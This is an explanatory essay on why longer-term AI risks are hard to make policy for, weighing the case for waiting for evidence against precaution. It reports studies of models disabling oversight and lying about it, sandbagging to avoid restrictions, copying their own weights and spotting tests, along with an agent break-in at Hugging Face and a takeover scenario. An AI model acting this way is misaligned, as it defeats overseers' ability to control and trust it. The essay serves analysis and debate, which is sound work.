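# Why longer-term AI risks are hard to make policy for: extrapolated capabilities, disputed evidence and present harms

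## What makes an AI risk extrapolated rather than observed

Policy on artificial intelligence (AI) deals partly with present harms, which come from systems in use today and which victims can already report. Criminals clone a relative's voice to steal money, and people use image generators to make sexual pictures of classmates and colleagues. Policy also deals with extrapolated risks, which involve damage that nobody has seen. A future system might escape human control, for example, or help an amateur build a biological weapon. Researchers infer these risks from trends in what AI can do, from tests and from argument. Some would be catastrophic, and specialists disagree about how likely they are, how soon they could arrive and what governments should do about them now.

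Most of the dispute is about general-purpose AI, which means systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can perform many kinds of task. It especially concerns frontier models, the most capable of these systems at any given time.

### A harm with victims and a harm without

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints from victims of internet crime and publishes yearly totals. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 complaints mention AI. They account for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost across all complaints. Investment scams make up $632 million of the AI-related losses. Calls in which a fraudster imitates a loved one in distress cost victims over $5 million.

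These figures are rougher than they look. The FBI had not recorded AI involvement in earlier years, so they don't show a trend. Victims often cannot tell that software wrote the messages or produced the voice. The FBI argues that many did not realise it, citing the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams of all kinds, but much of the gap between that total and the reported AI losses could be fraud that did not involve AI. A mention of AI also doesn't prove that the fraud would have failed without it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes systematic data on such crimes as limited. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but nobody seriously doubts that it exists or how it works.

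Loss of control has no recorded victims. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others think it implausible. Loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity.

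The evidence up to the end of 2025 came mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In others, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. One model was led to treat some code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) as its own, and copied them to a new server. But agents at the time consistently failed at longer tasks and could not get past the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control.

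In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that a real system had a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the developers intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

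How far the incident moves loss of control from an extrapolated risk to an observed one depends on the definition. The panel defines loss of control as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the incident comes close to that. People did stop the agents, so it falls short of the scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report*, where control is gone or nearly gone. The incident is an observed precursor, but the severe outcome is still an inference. The panel and the report are not fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

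### The chain of inference

Arguments for an extrapolated risk usually have four links. Biological weapons make a convenient example:

1. A capability trend continues. Models keep getting better at biology and at laboratory problem-solving.
2. A dangerous capability appears. A model can give a novice substantial help towards making a weapon.
3. Someone deploys or misuses the capability, or the system acts unsafely without anyone intending it. Here, a person who wants to cause mass harm gets access to the model and uses it.
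4. Existing defences fail. The model's safeguards do not block the requests, the person obtains the materials, and neither the police nor public health services contain the result.

All four links are documented for AI-enabled fraud. For biological weapons, the evidence weakens early in the chain. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices. Failing to rule out the second link is weaker evidence than demonstrating it. It also remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials, part of the fourth link, still holds people back.

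Strong evidence that an AI system has a dangerous capability does not show how much harm the capability causes in practice. In one persuasion experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, conversations with AI systems shifted people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, against 9 for conversations with other people. Yet only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. That figure may be too low, since it depends on somebody recognising AI content. But there are ordinary reasons why AI might persuade people less in practice than in experiments. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and people have more to lose by changing a belief they live by than a guess about trivia.

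In an example with invented numbers, the trend continues with probability 0.9; if it does, the dangerous capability appears with probability 0.5; if both happen, someone misuses the capability with probability 0.4; and if all three happen, defences fail with probability 0.2. The probability of harm by this route is the product, 3.6%. Being certain that the trend will continue would raise this only to 4%, while learning that defences fail twice as often as assumed would double it to 7.2%. A dispute about the trend can therefore take up a lot of attention even when the estimate depends more on other steps.

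Multiplying the probabilities of the links can also make the risk look too small. There may be many routes to a catastrophe, each improbable, and their probabilities add up. The links are not independent, because a system good enough to be dangerous may also be better at defeating the defences against it. Tests can also miss a capability that a model has. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean result at the second link is weaker evidence than it once was that the capability is absent.

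Critics who call a risk "speculative" usually mean that the later links in its causal path have too little support to justify costly policy. They disagree among themselves about which risks deserve the label.

### Three meanings of "longer-term"

Extrapolated risks are often called "longer-term" risks. The term combines distance in time, weakness of evidence and severity, which can vary separately. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) criticises a similar conflation among AI researchers, who had divided into "near-term" and "long-term" camps. It splits the distinction into four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its impacts are, how certain they are and how extreme they are.

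Confusion between how severe a risk is and how soon it might arrive had already undermined at least one debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect such systems any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume superhuman AI was imminent. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Bostrom and Etzioni actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now.

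A future risk can be well evidenced, as the risk of another severe pandemic is by the historical record of earlier ones. Evidence about current systems can also be poor, for example on whether models already on sale help novices work towards biological weapons. A long-term risk may come from a future system or from the lasting effects of one in use today. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise the possibility that injustices from current algorithms could lead to irreversible inequality. Here, "extrapolated" describes only the state of the evidence, not how near or severe a risk is.

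### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

When evidence is weak, decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, and economists have long distinguished degrees of this problem. In his 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, Frank Knight used the word "risk" only for situations with known probabilities. A casino knows the odds of its dice from their shape, and a life insurer knows its odds from mortality records. Under what economists now call Knightian uncertainty, people can say what might happen but have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to it. Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or even the list of possible outcomes.

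Ordinary payment fraud is close to Knight's "risk", because banks have long records of losses. AI-enabled fraud is less settled, because there is only one year of FBI totals. Loss of control belongs under deep uncertainty. Experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities it would take or on the odds, and the outcomes they describe range from little harm to extinction.

AI policy documents and everyday speech use "risk" for all of these, which can mislead readers when someone attaches a number. A researcher's 5% chance of catastrophe looks the same as an actuary's 5% chance of a claim, but only the actuary can check the estimate against thousands of past cases.

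### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make some decisions before the numbers improve, and the *International AI Safety Report* began as an attempt to help them. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments agreed to support a shared assessment of the science. The first full edition (Bengio, 2025) was the work of 96 experts. Thirty countries, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the European Union and the United Nations nominated its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The United States had a nominee on the first panel but does not appear in the second edition's published list of nominating countries.

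In both editions, the writers had full discretion over the content and recommended no policies. Bengio and colleagues add that including a risk does not imply that it is likely, severe or in need of government action. People who want opposite policies can therefore start from the same summary of the science, and governments still choose between those policies.

Policymakers face what has been called the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to gather and assess. If policymakers act too early, they may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed in the meantime.

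The report's own history illustrates the timing problem. Writing for the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI published early results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note warning that policymakers will often have to weigh imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. The second edition covers research published before December 2025, so it could not cover the Hugging Face incident. In an interview at its launch, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

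The 2026 edition also sorts risks by the support behind them. Bengio and colleagues count harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities among those with robust empirical evidence. For others, particularly risks from future capabilities, the support comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. These deserve different amounts of trust. A laboratory study can establish that a behaviour occurs, at least under the conditions the researchers chose. A modelling exercise shows what follows from its assumptions, which may be wrong. Theory can identify a possible failure without indicating how often it will happen.

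This edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, where it considers the dilemma most acute. It leaves bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered, to other assessments, and does not imply that they matter less.

The evidence dilemma resembles an older idea, the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge observed that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, which is when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are an unusually sharp case. A developer can withhold such a model before release, when little is known about how people will use it, but cannot recall it afterwards.

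Collingridge worried about technologies becoming too entrenched to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the worry that a hasty rule may become entrenched too. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct once they learn more, rather than relying on better forecasting. That advice is easier to follow for a reporting duty than for a ban or an irreversible release.

People disagree about what governments should do about extrapolated AI risks, and their views fall into four groups. Some want governments to wait until a risk has been demonstrated before imposing costly rules. Others want governments to act before anyone observes the harm, because the worst outcomes may leave no chance to correct the mistake. A third group puts present harms first and fears that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already hurting. A fourth favours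 rules that produce evidence, such as duties to test and report, or rules that take effect only when a stated capability appears or a stated event occurs.

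## The case for waiting until a risk is demonstrated

Most people who want governments to wait think research, testing and better defences can start now. They usually think burdensome restrictions, such as licences for developers or bans on releasing certain models, should come only after somebody has shown the harm, or at least a well-supported path to it. A mistaken restriction also does harm, and it can be hard to remove.

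### More commitment, more evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), the best-known statement of this position, holds that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. It warns that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't clearly understand the risk. Seventeen researchers published the paper in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of large AI models.

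They do not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. The obvious reading is that a policy is highly committal when it is expensive and hard to reverse. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a law costs 100 over its lifetime and would prevent damage of 500 if a suspected risk is real, which the government thinks has a 30% chance. Passing it now has an expected net benefit of 50. If a year of research would settle the question, the government could wait and pass the law only if the risk is real. Waiting has an expected net benefit of 120, minus 30% of the damage a real risk would do during that year, so it is better unless the year's damage would exceed about 233. But suppose the government could pass the law now and, if the risk proved false, repeal it after a year, having spent only 10. Waiting would then be better only if the year's damage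 stayed below about 23.

The example assumes that research settles the question within the year and that society can recover from the damage done in the meantime, but people who want early action doubt both assumptions.

Bommasani and colleagues expect much more powerful and risky models in the near future. They want early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of misuse after release, and they support transparency requirements for advanced models. But they object to rules whose details nobody has justified. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order, since revoked, both singled out models by the computing power used to train them, and the researchers saw no solid evidence for the chosen thresholds.

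They propose four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on the marginal risk that AI adds to each, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint that matches policies to conditions such as a new model capability or a demonstrated harm. The blueprint is the most useful of these for people who disagree, because they could agree on what a government should do after a large AI-enabled cyberattack without agreeing on how likely one is.

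However, it is hard to tell when anyone would have reached these milestones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that the AI Risk Repository, a public database, already classified AI risks before the proposal appeared, and that the last two milestones describe the ordinary early stages of writing regulation. Because the standard sets no level of proof and no end point, opponents of a law could use it to postpone the law indefinitely. Transformer noted in 2024 that many of the people calling for "evidence-based" policy doubted that AI could be catastrophic, which implied that policy should leave such risks alone until more was known.

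### Proof of marginal risk

Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems. In his view, decades of computing policy already apply to AI, so a new rule should address something the old ones miss. He thinks internet worms, programs that spread themselves from machine to machine, once met that test. His examples of bad policy include compulsory backdoors in encryption, which he says have failed every time and may weaken security.

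Casado cites Bommasani and colleagues in support, but he defines marginal risk more narrowly than they do. They count any risk that an AI model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines, while he counts only a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift" in policy. If AI doubled the losses from investment fraud, Bommasani and colleagues would find a large marginal risk, but Casado might find none, because investment fraud is old and already illegal.

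Casado supports his case with alarms that he considers false. Many people thought GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release. By the time he wrote, far more powerful models had been in use for years with, in his view, minimal effects on security threats. He also knew of no meaningful case of a deepfake skewing the 2024 US presidential election. These are fair points against predictions of an early disaster, but they are much weaker evidence about later models. Since he wrote, the FBI has recorded hundreds of millions of dollars in losses in fraud complaints that mention AI, and AI agents have broken into Hugging Face. Neither development settles how large the marginal risk is, but Casado's claim of minimal effects is out of date.

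A year earlier, in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023), he had made a broader case to a US Senate forum. He warned that large companies would exploit AI licensing to sideline start-ups, that limits on open-source models would damage security and academic research, and that the United States could lose its lead over China. The worry about licensing is serious, because an established company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a new one. But a high standard of evidence ought to apply to reassuring claims as well. Casado also told the senators that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their outputs, yet nine months later Bommasani and colleagues described scientific understanding of how these models function as very limited.

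Casado has a financial interest in the outcome. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, quotes him acknowledging that, as a venture capitalist, "clearly I've got a bias". He thought he should have a voice in the debate without driving it, and admitted that he had driven it over SB 1047. He objected mainly that the bill made developers liable, which he saw as a break with 30 to 40 years of software policy, though he allowed that this was "maybe" worth doing for AI.

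### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument furthest in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan was also one of the seventeen researchers whose work appeared in 2024, so the two works are not fully independent. They call AI "normal" because they think it changes society only as fast as people and institutions put it to use. They still compare its eventual impact to that of the Industrial Revolution.

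Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption comes from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One company's tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn by trial and error on the road. If harm comes mostly from deployment, as they think, slow adoption gives governments time to notice problems and respond.

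*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by forecasters at the AI Futures Project who expect much faster change, quotes these passages and disputes them. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that individuals often start using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. That is good evidence of fast uptake, but consulting a chatbot is very different from putting it in charge of patients' care.

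Some of the gravest risks do not depend on adoption by institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for misuse, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Accidents inside AI companies do not depend on it either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation at their developer. Slow adoption may therefore leave time to deal with job losses or faulty medical software, but it leaves much less time to deal with a hacker or an agent that escapes during a test.

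For those risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on other arguments, starting with the legitimacy of restrictions. They call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero, and they place catastrophe from misaligned AI firmly in that category. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. An emergency order against releasing a model that strangers might misuse would have all these features. The government would be limiting people's liberty because of a forecast that many of them reject, without first having to persuade a legislature. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification the more of these features a measure has.

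They also expect the powers to grow. Governments could at least partly enforce limits on nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. The methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to stop a dangerous capability from spreading would therefore need more and more control. It might begin with licences and end up requiring approval for every release or restricting where researchers can work.

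Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption as a cautionary example. In the 1990s the US government limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. The precedent is a good reason to be careful about restricting software, but officials then mainly feared losing access to criminals' messages, a far smaller harm than the ones people now fear from frontier AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a counterexample, in which the public accepted wider FBI surveillance after a wave of dynamite attacks. They consider some current measures modest, including controls on chip exports and voluntary testing before release.

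### Defences that do not depend on the forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want investment in resilience instead of restrictions. Their 2025 essay defines resilience as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025). Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which helps whether the customer learned the biology from a chatbot or a textbook. Hospitals, schools and power grids can use AI to find weaknesses in their own software, and governments can pay researchers to report them. These measures are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this adaptability with the "false comfort of prediction".

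They think trying to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have been futile. A sympathetic review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, concludes from this that new AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets.

Resilience has its best track record in computer security. For years, both attackers and defenders have had free tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match, and defenders made them a routine part of their work. But the transition was painful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that teenagers once took major websites offline and that earlier government action might have reduced the damage.

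A measure that helps under every forecast can still be too weak under the worst one. The AI Futures Project compares ordinary security precautions to a good password, which stops a common criminal but not a determined intelligence agency. In its forecast, a hostile AI far more capable than people would be like the agency, and the only reliable protection would be not to have built it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will surpass people to that degree in the areas that matter. The case for making resilience the main defence, rather than one of several, therefore depends partly on a prediction about how capable AI will become.

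The forecasters at the AI Futures Project also object to giving speculative risks less weight. In early March 2020, some commentators considered a COVID-19 pandemic unlikely because the warnings rested on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. The AI Futures Project thinks these commentators mistook deep uncertainty for safety. It acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. The COVID-19 case shows that waiting for proof can be a mistake, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

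### Granting the neglect but not the extinction warnings

In the autumn of 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and a wave of public warnings from AI company insiders, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in AI as Normal Technology. They agree with AI safety advocates that governments invest far too little in protecting against catastrophic risks. Their main example is pandemics, for which governments prepared poorly despite years of specific, inexpensive recommendations. They think computer security is in a worse state, because the field is not in the habit of modelling catastrophic failures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call his wording somewhat hyperbolic but think the possibility deserves study.

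They still reject warnings of human extinction as counterproductive and "sincere but simply wrong". In their view, AI amplifies weaknesses that societies already have, such as insecure software and poor preparation for epidemics. Each of these has a well-supported causal path to harm that does not involve superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. They conclude that governments should address those weaknesses now, and that making AI systems follow human intentions is the wrong way to address a problem like biological weapons.

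This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position more than a defence of inaction. But if years of well-founded, quantified warnings did not get governments to prepare for a pandemic, demonstrating a risk does not guarantee a response. Governments could hold off on restrictions and then fail to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the US federal government as bad at all of it. They think restrictions on a few companies are tempting partly because the president can impose them alone. They would rather repair the normal process of government, and they warn that failing to do so may force governments into harsher and less effective measures later. If that repair takes longer than the next few advances in AI, their preferred policy will not be in place when it is needed.

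### Who produces the evidence

A government that waits for evidence of harm before acting depends on the people who produce that evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that AI research systematically misses some kinds of harm, so such a government will neglect them.

AI companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, although other developers could have learned from one.

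Researchers also study what they can measure. They can easily catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic group and train it to stop, but the same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits, which is much harder to detect. Some benchmarks that developers use to assess harmlessness mostly measure a model's general capabilities.

A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues believe the successes made engineers more willing to dismiss safety warnings. The example only partly supports their argument, because the warnings were evidence that NASA wrongly discounted.

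These biases mostly hide risk, but others can exaggerate it. Researchers who look for dangerous behaviour design experiments to provoke it (some told models to pursue a goal "at all costs"), and striking results are easier to publish than dull ones. The objection to waiting is strongest where a company holds the relevant evidence and has a reason to keep it private, because the company can then decide when the government sees proof.

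### Tobacco, climate and artificial intelligence

Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel interests delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science was unsettled. To show how closely arguments against AI regulation resemble these earlier ones, they print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the sources. One is from a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from a 1990 article in which the physicist Fred Singer opposed drastic action on climate change. The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

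Calls for more evidence of AI risk are worded like earlier ones about smoking and climate change, but the evidence in those cases was stronger. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, based on studies of people who were ill or had died. By 1990 scientists had measured rising carbon dioxide for three decades and had long understood how it traps heat. Those who demanded more proof were resisting evidence that already existed. There are no victims to count from an AI system permanently escaping human control, and no comparably tested theory of how it would happen. The analogy fits better for AI-enabled fraud and intimate deepfakes, where harm is visible and growing. It also fits cyberattacks by AI agents better than it did before the summer of 2026.

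The ozone layer is a closer precedent for acting on a prediction. Scientists predicted damage to it before they detected any, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway note in a passage that Casper and colleagues quote. In 1978, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing the chemicals responsible, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. But the prediction rested on chemical reactions that researchers could test in a laboratory, and manufacturers could replace the gas in a spray can fairly cheaply. It is not clear that predictions about frontier AI can be tested as directly, or that developers have a similarly cheap substitute.

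The motives of tobacco and AI companies are also harder to compare. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas several heads of AI companies say publicly that theirs could be catastrophic. But AI companies have a similar conflict of interest, because they fund much of the research on their own products, employ many of the researchers and would bear the cost of regulation. That is a reason to check their claims independently. It does not show that the risks are real, and a demand for proof can be sound even when an interested party makes it.

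Casper and colleagues apply the point to the 2024 statement. They identify five of its seventeen authors who had ties to companies but were listed only under universities or research institutes. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of World Labs, Databricks and other technology firms. In October 2024 the authors added a disclaimer that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the text gave only their personal views. The disclaimer did not name the companies, so in February 2025 Casper and colleagues still considered the conflicts undisclosed. Their complaint is justified, since a policymaker weighing a call for restraint would want to know who might profit from it. But it doesn't refute the statement's argument, and the authors also endorsed transparency requirements that could burden those companies.

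The critics accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may build or release. On this point they are closer to Bommasani and colleagues than their tone suggests. But they don't think poor understanding justifies postponing documentation and reporting requirements, because those would supply the missing evidence.

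## The case for acting before harm is observed

Governments have usually learned to regulate dangerous technologies from accidents. Investigators take a crashed aircraft apart, find the faulty component and order airlines to replace it. People who want early action on AI think this method fails for the gravest extrapolated risks. They argue as follows:

1. Some of the harms would be irreversible, so nobody could apply the lessons of the first case.
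2. AI capabilities may advance faster than legislatures can pass laws.
3. Safeguards take years to build, and some depend on research that nobody has finished.
4. A government that demands observed harm before it acts will therefore act too late.

Researchers had warned of extreme risks from AI before *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) combined this argument with a detailed plan for governments. The paper's 25 authors included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They circulated a draft in 2023, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. They argued that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

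### Irreversible harm and the time to respond

The *Science* paper explains how a loss of control could become permanent. Developers train a system by rewarding something they can measure, which usually falls short of what they want, and the training examples never cover every situation the system will meet. The system could therefore end up with an unintended goal. If it were capable enough, it might pursue that goal by acquiring money, winning people's trust, planting security holes in software it helps to write and copying itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do. Companies and armies might also hand over control willingly, because checking every AI decision is expensive and their competitors may skip the checks. In either case, people would struggle to regain control.

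Bengio and colleagues cite three yearly trends behind the speed of AI progress. Spending on training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training methods were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends increased the effective computing power behind the leading models about tenfold a year. At that rate, a law that took three years to pass and enforce would apply to systems trained with roughly a thousand times more effective computing power than those its drafters had in mind. Capabilities do not grow in proportion to computing power, and the trends may not last, but legislators would still be writing rules for systems that change quickly.

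Safeguards develop slowly partly because few researchers work on them. The *Science* paper estimates that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, and it calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. More money might not be enough, since some problems may need breakthroughs. For instance, researchers cannot yet explain how large models reach their outputs, so they have to test the models by trial and error.

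Waiting for harm fails if a government needs more time to pass a law and get safeguards working than there is between the first convincing harm and the irreversible one. If the irreversible harm comes two years after the first convincing one and the response takes three, the safeguards are a year late. If the first convincing harm is itself irreversible, any response that waits for it comes too late to prevent it.

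The fourth step of the argument is therefore too strong. Waiting for observed harm guarantees that governments act too late only if no smaller harm comes early enough to be a useful warning. The attack on Hugging Face was one such warning. People stopped the agents, and investigators could study what they had done. But such warnings may become rarer as systems improve. Bengio and colleagues expected that advanced systems might behave differently when they are being evaluated, and a system that can hide its aims may fail less visibly as it becomes more dangerous. Governments also have to act on the warnings they get, and they largely failed to do so before COVID-19.

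Preparation makes the response faster whether or not a warning comes, so even people who want to wait for observed harm have a reason to support some preparation.

### Weak and strong precaution

The argument for acting early is a case of the precautionary principle. A forerunner of the principle guided German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it later appeared in at least fourteen international documents. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) shows that these versions are incompatible with one another.

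The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Governments adopted this version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. A group of scientists, officials and activists endorsed it at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998. The strictest versions prohibit an activity until scientists show that it will not cause the feared damage.

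Sunstein considers the weak form a truism, though a useful one when an industry demands unambiguous proof of harm. People buy smoke detectors without expecting a fire. Matching the response to the evidence is more difficult. He suggests that weak evidence might justify research, somewhat stronger evidence public disclosure, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls.

AI proposals range across the whole scale:

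| Proposal | What a developer must do or show | Form of precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Share information about failures | Weak |
| Mandatory testing, as in California's vetoed SB 1047 | Look for dangers before release | Weak |
| Requirements that tighten when a model reaches a stated capability | Add safeguards once the capability appears | Weak at first, stronger later |
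| Approval only with a satisfactory safety case | Show that the risks are within acceptable limits | Strong, but only for the most capable systems |
| A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe | Stop, and wait for scientific and public agreement | Strongest |

Bengio and colleagues support versions of the first four. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cross certain limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already make them. Developers would have to make the case because outside tests can easily miss a dangerous capability and governments may be unable to build the necessary expertise quickly. The *Science* paper proposes sparing small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy. It also argues that people who disagree about the future of AI could accept safety cases, because developers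 can more easily show that a system is safe when it cannot do much.

How strict such a rule is depends on what the developer has to prove. If the government accepts a small remaining risk, reviewing a safety case is much like approving a new medicine. If it accepts none, the rule amounts to a ban, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system carries no risk.

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, hosted by Shapira, that developing superintelligence should be banned until there is strong public support and a consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed a public statement with nearly the same conditions in October 2025. The statement went further than their *Science* paper, which urged governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally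 capable systems but did not call for a general ban. The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is similar to Tegmark's proposal.

### The dispute over speculative risk

Even a weak version of the principle applies only to threats that somebody takes seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophe from misaligned AI as speculative, meaning that research might show the risk to be zero. Their example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because an analyst who puts its chance in the next decade at 10% is mostly expressing doubt about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove that doubt.

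The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction in its 2025 reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Forecasters have no agreed method for estimating the probability of nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Estimates of nuclear and AI risk could both change greatly with facts that are still unknown, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will pursue goals of their own. The AI Futures Project admits that AI is the harder case, but sees the difference as one of degree.

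They also accuse Narayanan and Kapoor of applying the test selectively. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI will erode social trust, yet nobody has a precise model of that risk, and AI might conceivably improve it. If a lack of reliable probabilities disqualifies another risk, it should disqualify this one too.

The charge of inconsistency is persuasive, but the charge of incoherence goes too far. Nobody thinks the risk of nuclear war might turn out to be zero, because nuclear weapons exist and the United States has used them in war. Some informed people do think the risk of an AI takeover might turn out to be zero, so the two risks differ even if both probabilities are guesses.

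Speculative risks can still deserve priority. The risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 was speculative by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, and astronomers responded by observing the asteroid more closely. Research is worth more when it can settle whether a danger exists. AI is harder to study safely than an asteroid, because researchers may have to build more capable systems to learn how they behave, and building them may create the danger.

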